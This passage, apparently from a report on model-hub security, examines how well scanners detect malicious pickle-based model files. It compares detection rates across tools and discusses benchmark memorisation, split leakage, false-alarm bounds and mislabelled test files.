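A hub can also test changes more thoroughly than McAfee did. Before introducing a new rule, it can run the rule on the most popular models it stores and examine every new alarm. An antivirus company has no complete collection of its customers' programs, although `svchost.exe` was a well-known one.

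### Tests that reward memory

Developers of model scanners know the public malicious files, so a test on these files can make a scanner look better than it is. The reviewer's samples did the same for the antivirus product that detected only 5% of a virus's copies.

Ali and Case tested four static scanners on the malicious files in the PickleBall collection, published in 2025, and on the 41 malicious models they had found in spring 2026.

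| Scanner | 84 files in the PickleBall collection | 41 newly found models |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 94% | 56% |
| Fickling | 2% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 93% |

ModelScan and PickleScan did much worse on the new models. Their blocklists lacked several functions that connect to other computers, such as those for sending email, and they could not read some of the file formats. Fickling did better on the new models because it could not read PyTorch archives, but 19 of the new models were plain pickles, and it caught all of those. Ohayon and colleagues measured 88% for Fickling on nearly the same PickleBall files, so its score also depends heavily on how researchers run it.

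The 41 models are also an imperfect test because ModelShield found them, so they all contained payloads that acted in its sandbox. The comparison shows that a high score on the older collection is a poor predictor of performance on new attacks, but not how many malicious models each scanner misses across the hub.

A learned detector can memorise its test even more easily. Zhao and colleagues found ten malicious models from one account, all with reverse shells that pointed to computers in several countries. If researchers divide such files at random, the classifier may train on eight of the ten and be tested on the other two. The files might look identical to a classifier that uses only opcode frequencies, because the addresses are text, not opcodes. Ohayon and colleagues used ordinary splits of their collection and don't mention keeping related files together. A better test would keep all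 the files from one attacker on the same side of the split and use only files uploaded before the test files for training.

Tests also need far more harmless files to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* randomly chosen harmless files, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. ModelShield raised none on 252 files, so its rate could be as high as 1.2%, which would mean 8,400 false alarms on the models that MalHug examined. RE-MOAT, built by Digregorio and colleagues, raised none on almost 78,000 files. If those files were typical, it would raise at most 27 false alarms on the same models.

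The labels need checking too, because one of the 84 files labelled malicious in the PickleBall collection is benign. A perfect detector would pass that file and score 83. Only PickleBall and DynaHug scored 84 in Ali and Case's comparison. PickleBall blocked the mislabelled file because it had no list for the library concerned, and DynaHug flagged everything.
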